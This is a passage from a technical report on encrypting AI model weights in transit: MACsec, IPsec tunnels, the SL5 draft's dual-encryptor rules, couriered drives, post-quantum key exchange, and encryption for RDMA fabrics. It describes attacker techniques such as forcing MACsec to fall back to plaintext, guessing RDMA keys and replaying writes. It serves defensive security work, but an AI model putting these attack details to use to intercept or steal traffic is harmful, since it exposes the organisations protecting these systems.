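| Frames are authenticated but not encrypted | The session looks healthy | Check the control byte in the same capture |
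| The receiver accepts invalid frames | Error counters rise but nothing is dropped | Change one bit of a frame on its way; the receiver should discard it |
| MKA times out | The link drops without any optical errors | Suspend MKA on one switch for ten seconds during a test job |

Many switches offer a choice between "must secure", which blocks all traffic until MKA succeeds, and "should secure", which sends plaintext if MKA fails. Like a service mesh's permissive mode, "should secure" suits a gradual rollout, but it also gives an in-path attacker an easy way to turn encryption off. MKA messages have their own type code, 88 8E, so the attacker can block them and let everything else through. Each end then treats the other as gone and continues in plaintext. Every link that carries weights should use "must secure".

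MACsec needs suitable hardware at both ends, and some switches support it only on certain ports or at certain speeds. Servers often lack support, because a company may buy switches that support MACsec but keep network cards that don't. Linux can run MACsec in software, but this would probably be too slow to fill a 400 Gb/s link and doesn't cover RDMA traffic. The quickest check is to compare the number of active MACsec sessions with the number of fabric cables. A cluster with 2,000 cables should have 2,000 sessions, and any shortfall is the number of cables running without MACsec.

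The capture has to come from a tap on the cable. A mirrored switch port, which works well for testing storage encryption, shows frames after the switch has decrypted them, so a properly encrypted link would appear to fail. For the one-bit test, NIAP has its laboratories place a machine between the two devices to alter the frame. Only the strict validation setting guarantees that the receiver discards the altered frame.

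Under a "must secure" policy, a link stops carrying traffic when MKA times out. Devices send MKA messages every 2 seconds and time out after 6 seconds without receiving one from a neighbour, so an overloaded switch processor can bring down a link even when the cable is sound. A server with only one link then drops out of the training job, and thousands of accelerators may have to restart from the last checkpoint. Operators should give MKA messages priority over other work on the switch's processor and rehearse a software upgrade before the first long job.

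An expired CAK has the same effect. If the clocks of two switches differ by a minute, one may move to the next key while the other still uses the old one. Installing the new CAK early and overlapping the two keys' lifetimes by an hour or more prevents this.

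## Sending weights between data centres

In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying traffic from the fibre-optic cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres. According to the article, reprinted in The Tico Times as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), GCHQ fed the traffic into a buffer that could hold three to five days of it. The NSA's tools then decoded the companies' internal data formats and selected the information the agency wanted. Both companies had reportedly bought or leased cables for their exclusive use and had reason to think these private networks were safe.

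Google had started to encrypt its links before the article appeared. Lidzborski (2014) announced in *Staying at the forefront of email security and reliability* that by March 2014 Gmail encrypted every message that moved between the company's data centres. Yahoo had no public plan to encrypt its links when the article appeared, but it pledged to do so the next month and finished on 31 March 2014 (The Next Web, 2014).

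A company that sends unencrypted checkpoints over leased fibre takes the same risk today. Eavesdropping is also easier, because a checkpoint is one large transfer rather than millions of separate emails.

### Setting up an IPsec connection

IPsec encrypts IP packets, so it works over any network that carries them, including the internet. It uses one protocol, IKEv2, to authenticate the two ends and agree on keys, and another, ESP, to encrypt the packets. Suppose gateway A at a training site connects to gateway B at an inference site:

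1. A sends an IKE_SA_INIT message with the algorithms it supports, its half of a key exchange and a random number.
2. B replies with its choice of algorithms, its own half and its own random number. Both gateways compute the same secret and encrypt every later message.
3. A sends an IKE_AUTH message with its name, its certificate and a signature that covers its first message and B's random number. It also proposes which addresses the connection will serve, such as those of the checkpoint storage and the inference servers.
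4. B checks the certificate and signature, then replies with its own name, certificate and signature and accepts or narrows the list of addresses.
5. A makes the same checks, and the gateways start to exchange data.

The gateways derive their keys like this:

```
SKEYSEED = prf(Ni | Nr, shared secret)
KEYMAT   = prf+(SK_d, Ni | Nr)
```

Ni and Nr are the two random numbers, prf is a keyed hash function, and prf+ repeats it to produce as many bytes as the gateways need. The gateways derive the key SK_d from SKEYSEED and take the keys for the data from KEYMAT.

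The exchange creates two security associations, one for each direction. Each is a record of the key, the algorithm, the next packet number and the expiry time. Gateways replace the associations before they expire, and can run a new key exchange each time. Operators should turn this option on, because otherwise every replacement key also comes from SK_d, and an attacker who breaks the first key exchange can decrypt everything that follows.

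ESP has two modes. With AES-GCM and IPv4, the packets look like this (sizes in bytes):

```
Transport: original IP header 20 | SPI 4 | number 4 | IV 8 | encrypted contents | tag 16
Tunnel:    new IP header 20      | SPI 4 | number 4 | IV 8 | encrypted packet   | tag 16
```

The SPI identifies the security association, so the receiver knows which key to use. The IV forms part of the nonce. Transport mode keeps the original IP header and suits two servers that communicate directly. Tunnel mode encrypts the whole original packet and adds a header with the gateways' addresses, so an eavesdropper on the cable can see traffic between the two sites but not which servers are involved. The weights still cross each site's internal network in plaintext unless TLS or another method protects them there.

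Each gateway also has a list of rules for whether to encrypt, discard or pass traffic for each range of addresses. If a range is missing, or a routing change sends packets out through another port, weights can leave the site unencrypted while the tunnel appears to be working. A tester should shut down the tunnel and check that a transfer fails, then repeat the test for every route out of the site.

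### Filling a 400 Gb/s link

Tunnel mode turns a 1,500-byte packet into one of 1,556 bytes, which is too large for a network with the usual 1,500-byte limit. The gateway may split the packet in two, and the receiving gateway must then reassemble it before decrypting it. Reassembly often fails at 400 Gb/s because IPv4 labels the pieces of each packet with a 16-bit number, and the gateway would run through all 65,536 values in about 2 milliseconds. If one piece goes missing, the receiver can join the other to a piece of a different packet with the same number. The authentication check catches the mistake, but both packets are lost.

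Larger packets on the cable avoid the split. If the route accepts 9,000 bytes, servers can send packets of up to 8,946 bytes through the tunnel. They also reduce the work, because the gateway handles 5.6 million packets a second instead of 33 million. Leased circuits don't always accept 9,000-byte packets, so engineers should test the whole route from a server at one site to a server at the other. This command sends a packet of exactly 8,946 bytes and forbids splitting:

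```
ping -M do -s 8918 10.2.0.7
```

If a small ping works and this one fails, logins and short commands will work normally while checkpoint transfers hang.

A single tunnel can also be too slow. Each security association has one packet counter, so software usually processes it on one processor core. If a core encrypts and copies 2 gigabytes per second, as assumed earlier, one association carries 16 Gb/s and takes 1,000 seconds to send the 2 TB model. Filling a 400 Gb/s link takes 25 associations, each on its own core. A 2024 extension to IKEv2 lets gateways create a separate association for each core. Dedicated encryptors and some network cards handle IPsec in hardware and need fewer associations.

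Routers cause a similar bottleneck. When several cables join two sites, a router normally chooses one by hashing a packet's addresses and port numbers. Every packet in a tunnel has the same outer addresses, so a tunnel across four 100 Gb/s cables may use only one of them. Operators can spread the load by giving each tunnel its own pair of addresses or by wrapping ESP in UDP packets with different port numbers.

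Some networks instead spread the packets of a single tunnel over all the cables. Packets then arrive out of order, and the receiver's protection against replay can discard valid ones. A common default is to accept packets numbered up to 64 behind the newest. With 9,000-byte packets at 400 Gb/s, 64 packets pass in 11.5 microseconds, during which light travels about 2.3 kilometres through fibre. If one cable is longer than another by more than this, many packets that take the longer route will arrive too late. The window the receiver needs is:

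```
window = speed of one association × difference in delay / packet size
```

For a 1-millisecond difference in delay, equivalent to 200 kilometres of fibre, one association at 400 Gb/s needs a window of about 5,600 packets. Splitting the traffic helps here too, because each of 25 associations at 16 Gb/s needs a window of only 222. TCP treats the lost packets as a sign of congestion and slows down, but the gateway's replay counter shows whether the window caused the losses. If it did, operators should enlarge the window rather than turn replay protection off.

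Packet numbers can also run out, as they do in MACsec, so both gateways should require IPsec's 64-bit option, called extended sequence numbers.

### IPsec and MACsec on dedicated fibre

A company with its own fibre between two sites can also use MACsec, whose frames and keys work the same way as inside a building.

| | IPsec tunnel between gateways | MACsec between the sites' edge switches |
|---|---|---|
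| Network required | Any IP network | Dedicated fibre or wavelength, or a carrier circuit that passes MACsec frames |
| Speed | Depends on processor cores or special hardware | Full speed of the port |
| Bytes added to a 1,500-byte packet | 56 | 32 |
| Addresses an eavesdropper sees | The two gateways | The hardware addresses at the two ends of the link |
| Plaintext between the sites | None | In any router along the way |

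MACsec is usually the better choice for a direct fibre. It can use the link's full bandwidth without any of the tuning above, and the optical amplifiers on a long cable boost the signal without decrypting it. Microsoft gives similar reasons for using MACsec between its regions, and mentions IPsec's processing overhead and complexity. But if the route passes through a router in a third building, that router holds the keys and can decrypt the weights. IPsec offers better protection in that case, because only the gateways at the two ends can decrypt the traffic.

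A carrier's Ethernet service falls between these cases. The carrier's switches may drop the messages that MACsec uses to agree on keys, because the switches treat frames with certain types or hardware addresses as instructions meant for them. Cisco has sold an adapted version, WAN MACsec, since 2012. It lets operators work around differences between carriers and can avoid encrypting the tag that the carrier needs to sort traffic.

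### What cloud operators encrypt

The large cloud companies now encrypt the kind of link that the NSA and GCHQ tapped. AWS (2025) says it encrypts all traffic between its data centres by default, both within a Region, its term for a group of sites in one area, and between Regions. It says it uses MACsec and encryption in the optical equipment, and that it encrypts traffic between Regions before the traffic leaves a secured building.

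According to its *Encryption overview*, Microsoft applies MACsec from point to point whenever Azure customers' traffic travels between data centres outside areas it controls. In October 2026 CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, announced that it uses MACsec to encrypt data moving across its backbone. This was part of a security package intended to keep CoreWeave out of the customer's "trust chain", but MACsec can't do that because CoreWeave's routers have to decrypt the traffic to forward it. A customer who doesn't want to trust CoreWeave therefore has to encrypt the weights before sending them.

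The same applies at AWS and Microsoft. Customers also can't tap a cloud company's fibre to check its claims, so they depend on its documents, contracts and auditors. They can remove most of this dependence by using TLS between their own servers or by encrypting each shard before it leaves the machine. On AWS, a feature introduced in November 2025 can find resources that still allow plaintext traffic inside a customer's private network.

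Cloud encryption may also not cover the link between the customer's own building and the cloud. According to Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements*, traffic over the private peering option of ExpressRoute, Azure's private connection service, isn't currently encrypted. Customers can run a VPN over the connection, or use MACsec if they buy ExpressRoute Direct. A company that assumes "private" means encrypted could send its weights to Azure in plaintext, and Microsoft would encrypt them only when it sends them onward.

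### The SL5 draft's rules

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes much further. It allows network links between facilities only if each link has at least two inline encryptors in series at the facility boundary. These are separate boxes that encrypt everything passing through them. They must come from different suppliers, a principle the NSA calls the "Rule of Two", and each must contain a cryptographic module validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. Level 3 modules must detect when someone opens their covers and erase their keys.

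At the sending site, traffic passes through supplier X's encryptor and then supplier Y's. At the receiving site, it passes through Y's and then X's. An attacker on the cable has to break both layers. If an attacker had a 5% chance of knowing a usable flaw in each product, and the flaws were independent, the chance of knowing one in both would be 0.25%.

In practice the flaws may not be independent. Two suppliers can use the same chip or software library, and two products that rely on the same elliptic curve for key exchange will both fail if someone breaks the curve. An administrator with access to both boxes can also turn off both layers. A buyer should ask what each product contains, use a different key-exchange method in each, and have a different administrator manage each box.

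The draft has a separate rule for Weight Enclaves, the isolated networks where machines have direct access to weights. Any traffic that leaves the secured area around an enclave, even if encrypted, must travel in a physically protected line, such as a hardened pipe with an alarm. US rules for rooms that handle classified information require such a line only for unencrypted traffic. A protected line is practical between neighbouring buildings but hardly practical across a continent.

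Combined with the limit on outgoing data and the ban on direct connections between enclaves, the rules allow these routes:

| What moves | Permitted route | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Code and research data outside the enclaves | Network link between facilities | Two encryptors from different suppliers |
| Small outputs from an enclave | Network, up to the outgoing limit | Encryption, plus a protected line wherever the traffic leaves the secured area |
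| Weights going to another enclave | Encrypted physical media | Encryption and physical safeguards during transport |

The encryptors and the protected line stop someone who taps the cable, but not malicious software inside an enclave, which could send the weights through both encryptors to an accomplice at the other site. The ban on direct links and the limit on outgoing data address that threat.

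Training one model across several sites conflicts with the second set of rules, because a limit strict enough to stop theft will usually block training too. The sites have to exchange gradients, the corrections that each site calculates for the weights. For the example model, one uncompressed set of gradients in BF16 takes up 2 TB, as much as the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues leave the matter open because they don't know whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker, even with several validated encryptors in series. They ask for evidence on this and for training methods that could work with physical deliveries. Even with better encryptors, a direct link between enclaves would give an attacker inside one of them a fast way to move the weights, so relaxing the ban would also require confidence that the second enclave is as secure as the first.

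The extra encryptors also make outages more likely. A link has four encryptors, two at each site, and a fault in any of them stops the traffic. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the link is down for about 35 hours a year, compared with 17.5 for a link with one encryptor at each site. The draft lists backup arrangements for encryptors as another open question. A cable that bypassed a failed encryptor would restore traffic but remove that encryptor's protection, so the spare path needs two encryptors of its own at each site.

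### Cisco's CloudSec flaw

A 2023 flaw in CloudSec, a feature of some Cisco switches that encrypts traffic between data centres, shows how a second supplier can help. According to NIST's *CVE-2023-20185 Detail*, an attacker between the sites could intercept the encrypted traffic, break the encryption and read or alter the data. Cisco attributed the flaw to its implementation of the ciphers and classified it as a use of insufficiently random values. The cipher may therefore have been sound, as in the earlier example of a repeated nonce.

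HKCERT's *Cisco warns of bug that lets attackers break traffic encryption* reports that Cisco found the problem during its own security testing. It affected three switch configurations in the Nexus 9000 series, and only when they ran in a particular mode across several sites with CloudSec turned on. Cisco decided not to release a fix and told customers to disable the feature. The Government of British Columbia's *Cisco ACI Multi-Site CloudSec Security Advisory* gives the same advice but also says that a patch exists, which contradicts NIST's entry and the advisory's own summary of Cisco's position.

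Customers who relied on CloudSec alone had to choose between broken encryption and no encryption until they could install something else. With another supplier's encryptor in series, an attacker who broke CloudSec would still have had to break the second device's encryption. Customers could also have disabled CloudSec immediately without exposing traffic. A second Cisco product might have helped too, but customers would have had to find out whether it shared the faulty code.

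We can't tell from one case how often such flaws occur. CloudSec was also a switch feature, not a dedicated encryptor like those the SL5 draft requires, and a Level 3 validation might have caught the problem. The case is still good evidence for the rule, because the flaw was in a large supplier's finished product and the supplier never fixed it. For a company that doesn't need SL5, running TLS from an unrelated software library inside one supplier's MACsec gives much of the same benefit at little extra cost.

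### Sending a checkpoint by courier

A courier's effective bandwidth is the size of the load divided by the total time:

```
bandwidth = size / (time to write + travel time + time to read)
```

The table assumes a four-hour door-to-door journey and drives that write and read 5 gigabytes per second. The last row is for a day of hourly checkpoints on 24 drives, which the sites write and read in parallel.

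| Load | 400 Gb/s link | Courier | Courier's effective bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB | 40 s | 4 h 13 min | 1.05 Gb/s |
| 14 TB | 280 s | 5 h 33 min | 5.6 Gb/s |
| 336 TB | 1 h 52 min | 5 h 33 min | 134 Gb/s |

Carrying more data per trip raises the courier's bandwidth but doesn't shorten the journey. Four hours is a small delay for a finished model that has already been through weeks of testing. A courier can also carry daily backups of training checkpoints, although a disaster at the main site could then destroy more than a day of work.

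The delay is much more serious for reinforcement learning. If the training machines produce new weights every ten minutes, a 2 TB update that travels by courier arrives about 25 versions late. Ordinary training across sites exchanges gradients at every step, often within seconds, so it can't use couriers. Some methods need far fewer exchanges. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, typically lets each site train alone for about 500 steps, or 83 minutes at ten seconds a step. Daily deliveries would stretch the gap to 8,640 steps, about 17 times as long, and the sites' versions of the model might drift too far apart to combine well.

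A drive is also a complete copy of the model that someone can steal without access to the network. The sending site should encrypt every shard, record the drive's serial number and seal the drive in a case that shows tampering. It should send the key separately, and only after the receiving site confirms that the right drive arrived intact. If the key travels over a network, the key exchange has to be as strong as it would be for sending the weights themselves, because a thief who copies the drive can keep the copy and try to break the exchange later. The receiving site should also treat the drive as a possible carrier of malicious software, and erase or destroy it after use.

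### Recorded traffic

An eavesdropper can do the same with network traffic. A full 400 Gb/s link carries 4.3 petabytes a day, but an attacker who can recognise the transfer from its size and timing needs to keep only the 2 TB of ciphertext and the few kilobytes of key exchange before it. Both fit together on one ordinary disk. AES-256 will probably protect the ciphertext for decades, so the attacker's best hope is to break the key exchange.

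A transfer is safe from this only if:

```
years until the key exchange breaks > years until migration + years the weights stay valuable
```

Suppose a company switches to a stronger key exchange in six months, and its weights stay valuable for three years after they are sent. The old exchange must then resist attack for the next three and a half years to protect the last transfer that used it. If Valsorda's inference about 256-bit curves is right, it may be broken before then.

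How long weights stay valuable depends on what the thief wants. A competitor gains most in the first year or two, before newer models overtake the stolen one. Someone looking for ways around a model's safeguards can still benefit after that if its successors share its weaknesses. Private information that the model memorised in training may stay sensitive for much longer, and a model that can help build a weapon keeps that ability even if better models exist. It is reasonable to plan on protecting most frontier weights for five years, and those of a model with dangerous abilities for ten or more, though both figures are judgements.

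New transfers need a hybrid key exchange. IKEv2 adds ML-KEM as an extra stage:

1. The gateways run the usual first exchange with an elliptic curve and agree to add ML-KEM.
2. Gateway A creates an ML-KEM key pair and sends the public key, which is 1,184 bytes long in the middle-sized version, ML-KEM-768.
3. Gateway B uses that public key to create a random secret and an encrypted copy of it, and returns the 1,088-byte copy.
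4. A recovers the secret, and both gateways mix it into their keys before they authenticate each other.

```
SKEYSEED(1) = prf(SK_d(0), ML-KEM secret | Ni | Nr)
```

SK_d(0) comes from the elliptic-curve exchange, so an eavesdropper has to break both that exchange and ML-KEM to compute the new keys. The gateways send the ML-KEM messages separately because IKEv2 can't split its first message into smaller ones, and many firewalls drop packets that the network has split.

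TLS combines both parts in its normal handshake. With X25519MLKEM768, the client's key share grows from 32 to 1,216 bytes and the server's from 32 to 1,120, which is negligible for a transfer of several gigabytes. Both protocols also need post-quantum signatures, though not to protect recorded traffic.

Gateways that don't support ML-KEM can often mix in a secret that an administrator installed on both sides. A 2020 IKEv2 extension does this for the keys that encrypt data. The secret should be 256 random bits, different for each pair of gateways, and must reach the other site without relying on the suspect key exchange.

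Most official deadlines are too late for frontier weights. The NSA generally requires new equipment for US national security systems to support post-quantum algorithms from January 2027, and it expects VPNs and routers to use only those algorithms by 2030. Its rules, called CNSA 2.0, specify ML-KEM-1024, the largest version of ML-KEM. NIST's 2024 draft timetable would have allowed key exchange with P-256 until 2035. Both schedules predate Anthropic and OpenAI's December 2026 joint statement, and the companies' target of the first half of 2027 is a better guide. A company that controls both ends of a link can often switch sooner.

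Supporting the hybrid exchange isn't enough if the software can fall back to the old one. Testers can check a TLS server with a recent version of OpenSSL:

```
openssl s_client -tls1_3 -groups X25519 -connect registry.lab.example:443
openssl s_client -tls1_3 -groups X25519MLKEM768 -connect registry.lab.example:443
```

The first command should fail and the second should complete the key exchange. For IPsec, the tester should try to connect to the gateway without ML-KEM and confirm that the connection is rejected.

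None of this protects transfers that an attacker has already recorded. The company should use its inventory to list the weights that have left its buildings protected only by an elliptic-curve key exchange. Changing keys now can't protect those copies, so decisions about the models, such as how much to rely on their weights staying secret, should allow for the possibility that someone will eventually read them.

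## Encrypting traffic between accelerators

Encrypting the links between sites does not protect weights inside a cluster, where accelerators exchange them far more often. Communication can take up a large share of training time, as Avesani, Gu and colleagues explain in *The Life of a Token* (2026), so engineers use RDMA to transfer data without involving the CPUs. The network cards and accelerators then have to do the encryption.

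### How an RDMA write works

Suppose server A sends part of a layer to server B:

1. B's program registers a buffer with B's network card. The card returns a remote key, or rkey, a 32-bit number tied to that buffer.
2. B sends the buffer's address and rkey to A, often over an ordinary TCP connection.
3. A's program asks its own card to write the data to that address.
4. A's card reads the data and splits it into packets. With a feature called GPUDirect RDMA, it can read directly from an accelerator's memory.
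5. B's card checks the connection number, packet number, rkey and address range. It then writes the data to memory without involving B's processor.

On Ethernet, RDMA usually runs as RoCE v2, which puts each message inside UDP packets. The first packet of a write looks like this (sizes in bytes):

```
IP 20 | UDP 8 | transport header 12 | address 8 | rkey 4 | length 4 | data up to 4,096 | ICRC 4
```

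*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) points out that RDMA has no built-in encryption, so an eavesdropper can read every field, including the weights and the rkey. The ICRC is a checksum that catches transmission errors. It uses no secret, so an in-path attacker who alters the weights can recompute it.

InfiniBand also has partition keys. A central program, the subnet manager, assigns each port one or more of these 16-bit numbers, and a card drops packets whose number doesn't match. This separates jobs that don't try to bypass the check, much as virtual networks do on Ethernet. But the number travels unencrypted in every packet, and a match doesn't prove who sent the packet.

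These checks are weak against a deliberate attacker. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) found that network cards generated memory keys in predictable patterns, so an attacker could guess a key and read or overwrite another program's memory. In *NeVerMore* (2022), a program without administrator rights inserted packets into another program's RDMA connection on the same machine, even when IPsec protected the connection. Encryption between network cards therefore protects traffic on the cables and switches, but it doesn't isolate customers who share a server.

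### IPsec in the network card

RoCE packets are IP packets, so IPsec can protect them. Because RDMA bypasses the kernel, the network card has to do all the IPsec work, including adding the header and checking packet numbers. Linux calls this packet offload. The more common crypto offload doesn't work for RDMA, because the card runs the cipher but the kernel still builds the header.

Software on the server usually negotiates the keys with IKEv2 and loads them into the card. An attacker who controls the operating system can therefore obtain them. With two security associations for each pair of endpoints, a cluster of N endpoints needs:

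```
associations = N × (N − 1)
```

Connecting every pair of 10,000 endpoints takes 99,990,000 one-way associations, and each card has to store 19,998 of them. At an assumed 256 bytes each, those take up 5 megabytes, which may not fit in the card's fastest memory. Few clusters need every association. In a ring exchange, each endpoint sends to only one neighbour. A job with 1,000 endpoints needs at most 1,998 associations per card, and models that route different words to different accelerators come closer to the maximum.

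IETF's *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a draft extension to IPsec, would reduce this storage by letting endpoints derive keys when they need them. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*, IPsec is also limited in a shared cluster because it doesn't identify which job a packet belongs to. Two jobs that run on the same pair of servers may use the same key.

The receiver detects replayed packets by tracking a window of packet numbers, as an IPsec gateway does. An observer can still read the IP header, the security association's index and the packet number. Transport mode hides RoCE's UDP port numbers, so operators may need to wrap the packets in UDP, the same method that spreads a tunnel's traffic over several cables.

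### PSP

Google designed PSP, the PSP Security Protocol, so that a network card could handle a very large number of encrypted connections. The receiving card derives each key instead of storing it:

```
key = KDF(device key, SPI)
```

KDF is a key derivation function, which turns one key into many unrelated-looking ones. The SPI is a 32-bit index. To let A send data to B, the two servers do the following:

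1. B's card picks an unused index and derives a key from it.
2. B sends the index and the key to A over a connection that is already secure, such as TLS.
3. A encrypts its packets with the key and puts the index in each header.
4. B's card reads the index, derives the key again and decrypts the packet.

The Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol* requires the card to make it impossible to read the device key out of the hardware. In a cluster of 10,000 endpoints where every pair communicates, each endpoint must store at least 9,999 sending keys but only two device keys, the current one and its predecessor.

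Cards usually replace the device key once a day and keep the previous one, and one bit in the header indicates which of the two the receiver should use. A connection's key therefore stops working after one to two days. A training job that runs for weeks has to set up its connections again each time, before their keys expire, or it will stop.

A PSP receiver stores nothing for each connection, so it can't keep a window of packet numbers to detect replays. PSP relies on the protocol above it, such as TCP, to reject them. An observer can see the IP, UDP and PSP headers. The sender can leave the first part of the enclosed packet unencrypted, which helps with troubleshooting but may reveal more about the job.

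PSP has no standard key exchange. Applications might start with TLS and switch to PSP if both cards support it, which creates the same risk of a silent fallback as optional TLS does for storage. An in-path attacker can also tamper with TCP's sequence numbers before the switch and delete the start of the encrypted data without the receiver noticing. The kernel's developers suggest that applications send a special message to mark where PSP begins.

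Linux supports PSP only for TCP and has no software version for network cards that lack it. RDMA traffic therefore needs either a vendor's own software or a transport such as Google's Falcon, which can carry RDMA and use PSP.

### Ultra Ethernet's Transport Security Sublayer

Ultra Ethernet is a replacement for RoCE developed by a consortium of chip, network and cloud companies. Its security layer, the Transport Security Sublayer (TSS), uses one shared key for a group of endpoints, which the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UEC 1.0 spec* (2025) calls a secure domain. A domain can cover one or more jobs, and a management service controls its membership and distributes the key. The key then stays inside the part of the network card that runs TSS.

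Every card must support direct mode, in which all members encrypt with the shared key itself. In cluster mode, which is recommended but not compulsory, each sender has its own key:

```
key   = KDF(domain key, "U1" | epoch | rekey | source)
nonce = (source | epoch | counter) XOR mask
```

The source is the sender's number or IP address, and the counter goes up by one with every packet. To prevent a repeated nonce, the management service advances the epoch when, for example, a card has rebooted and lost its counter. The rekey value comes from the upper bits of the counter, so both ends move to a new key without exchanging a message.

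Automatic key changes matter at these speeds. The consortium settled on a limit of between 2²⁷ and 2^34.5 packets per key, depending on the assumptions about the attacker. A card that sends 4,096-byte packets at 400 Gb/s reaches the lower limit in 11 seconds and the upper one in 33 minutes. In the specification's example, cluster mode changes keys every 2³² packets, or about every six minutes at that rate. Cluster mode is the better choice for a large job because each sender's packets count against a separate key.

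A cluster of 10,000 endpoints running one job needs one domain key, or two during a key change. If it runs ten jobs in separate domains, it needs ten. Because the members of a domain share a key, any member can read all of the job's traffic and impersonate any other member, even in cluster mode. An attacker who extracts the key from one card can do the same. When a server leaves for repair, the management service should therefore give the remaining members a new key.

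A third mode suits a server with many clients, such as one that distributes weights to inference machines. The server derives a different key for each client from a master key that it alone holds, so one client can't read another's traffic.

TSS leaves replay protection to the layers above it, and Ultra Ethernet's delivery layer provides it for only two of the four delivery methods:

| Delivery method | What stops a replay |
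|---|---|
| Reliable, in order | The receiver rejects old packet numbers |
| Reliable, any order | The receiver applies each packet only once |
| Reliable, for operations that are safe to repeat | Nothing in the transport |
| Unreliable | The application, or a rule that rejects old epochs |

The third row matters when the traffic includes weights. Writing the same data twice in succession is harmless, but if the key is still valid, an attacker could restore old weights by replaying a write after the buffer has received a newer version. Operators can turn this method off.

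Old packets could also cause harm at the start of a connection. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) describes two defences. The sender can request a random starting number from the receiver, which adds a round trip, or both sides can store the number where the last connection ended and reject anything lower. Endpoints must also close an encrypted connection after two billion packets. A connection with a 400 Gb/s link to itself can reach that limit in under three minutes.

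In the most private configuration, an observer sees only the IP and UDP headers, a short field that helps switches spread traffic, and the TSS header. Operators can leave more of the transport header readable. The switches never hold the key, but they can mark packets to signal congestion or truncate them when a queue is full. TSS can't authenticate those changes, so an attacker who controls a switch can slow a job down.

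Forged packets can do more harm, because a card that receives more packets with bad tags than a set threshold must drop all traffic in that domain and alert the management service. This limits attempts to guess a valid tag, but it also lets an attacker who can insert packets stop a job. An operator should know the threshold and treat the alert as a possible attack.

The specification also doesn't define how the management service communicates with the cards. AES with 256-bit keys resists quantum computers, but that helps little if the domain key arrives over a connection with a weak key exchange. The management service is an attractive target because it holds the keys for every job.

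### Comparing the three designs

The table assumes 10,000 endpoints that all communicate with each other in one job.

| | IPsec in the card | PSP | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys stored per endpoint | 19,998 | At least 9,999 for sending, plus 2 device keys | 1, or 2 during a change |
| Who can read traffic from A to B | A and B | A and B | Every member of the job |
| Replay protection | Window for each association | Transport above PSP | Delivery layer, for two of its four methods |
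| Headers always visible | IP and IPsec | IP, UDP and PSP | IP and TSS |

PSP and IPsec limit the damage from a stolen key better than TSS does. The difference matters less for training, because each endpoint in fully sharded training receives the whole model anyway. It matters more when one network carries several customers' jobs, but giving each job its own TSS domain solves most of that problem. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* notes that an Ultra Ethernet endpoint belongs to one job and can interact only with endpoints in the same job.

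All three begin at the network card. Between the accelerator and the card, the weights cross the server's internal PCIe connection, which needs its own encryption.

### What a company can buy in late 2026

IPsec is the easiest to obtain. NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 cards run it in hardware, and Linux has supported IPsec packet offload for RoCE on NVIDIA cards since 2023. Encryption hardware is common in network cards of up to 800 Gb/s, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). However, many products encrypt only ordinary IP traffic, so it is worth asking the vendor for a demonstration with RDMA.

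ConnectX-7 also supports PSP, and Broadcom included it in Thor Ultra, an 800 Gb/s card that it announced in October 2025.

TSS is harder to find. It is an optional part of Ultra Ethernet, so a card can carry the Ultra Ethernet name without it. Broadcom, for example, markets Thor Ultra as an Ultra Ethernet card but advertises PSP as its encryption. Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)* describes a TSS engine that runs at up to 1.6 Tb/s, which chip designers can license for future cards. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* explains that cards supporting both Ultra Ethernet and RoCE will need IPsec as well as TSS, because TSS doesn't protect RoCE.

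Anyone buying cards from two vendors should test them together, because two cards that create the nonce's mask differently in direct mode can't decrypt each other's packets. The latest version of the specification, from July 2026, clarifies how to create the mask (Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026)).

The InfiniBand standard offers partition keys and other access checks but no encryption, and IPsec can't protect its native RDMA packets because they aren't IP packets. Some NVIDIA cards can encrypt blocks of data with AES-XTS as they send them, but that mode was designed for disks and has no authentication tag, so the receiver can't detect changes. Accelerators can encrypt the traffic themselves, but then switches can't read the gradients to add them up in transit, which is a popular InfiniBand feature. Most InfiniBand clusters will therefore have to keep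 these links in the inventory as exceptions protected by locked rooms. A company that wants to encrypt its next cluster has a good reason to choose Ethernet.

### Links inside the server and rack

The scale-up fabric usually stays within one rack, where a tap is harder to install, but it can carry the whole model. NVIDIA encrypts it as part of confidential computing, so support depends on the generation of GPU:

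| Hardware | Largest group with encrypted links | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | One GPU, over PCIe | The eight-GPU mode leaves NVLink unencrypted |
| HGX B200 and B300 | Eight GPUs, over NVLink | One server |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs, over NVLink | Announced in January 2026 for release in the second half of the year |
| UALink 1.0 | Up to 1,024 accelerators | Optional; few products so far |

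The eight-GPU figure comes from NVIDIA, which also describes Vera Rubin as its first system with confidential computing across a whole rack. So the protection on an eight-GPU server may not extend to a 72-GPU Blackwell rack.

PCIe connects the processor to the accelerators and network cards. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, treats this connection as open to eavesdropping and tampering. PCIe's optional Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) feature protects the traffic with AES-GCM. Link IDE protects a single connection between two ports, so data passing through a PCIe switch is in plaintext inside the switch. Selective IDE protects traffic end to end, and the switch only forwards it. A companion standard, TDISP, lets a protected virtual machine check a device before giving it access to memory.

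A chip that supports IDE may not be using it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that software on the CPU encrypted bulk copies over PCIe with the OpenSSL library and passed them through temporary buffers. The tested system also encrypted the commands sent to the GPU and the traffic between GPUs over NVLink.

UALink is an alternative to NVLink that AMD and other companies support. APNIC's *Scale-up fabrics* (2025) describes it alongside a competing specification from Broadcom, Scale-Up Ethernet. UALink's security option, UALinkSec, encrypts and authenticates requests and responses between accelerators, so operators don't have to trust the switches. Buyers can't count on it until vendors demonstrate it in a finished product.

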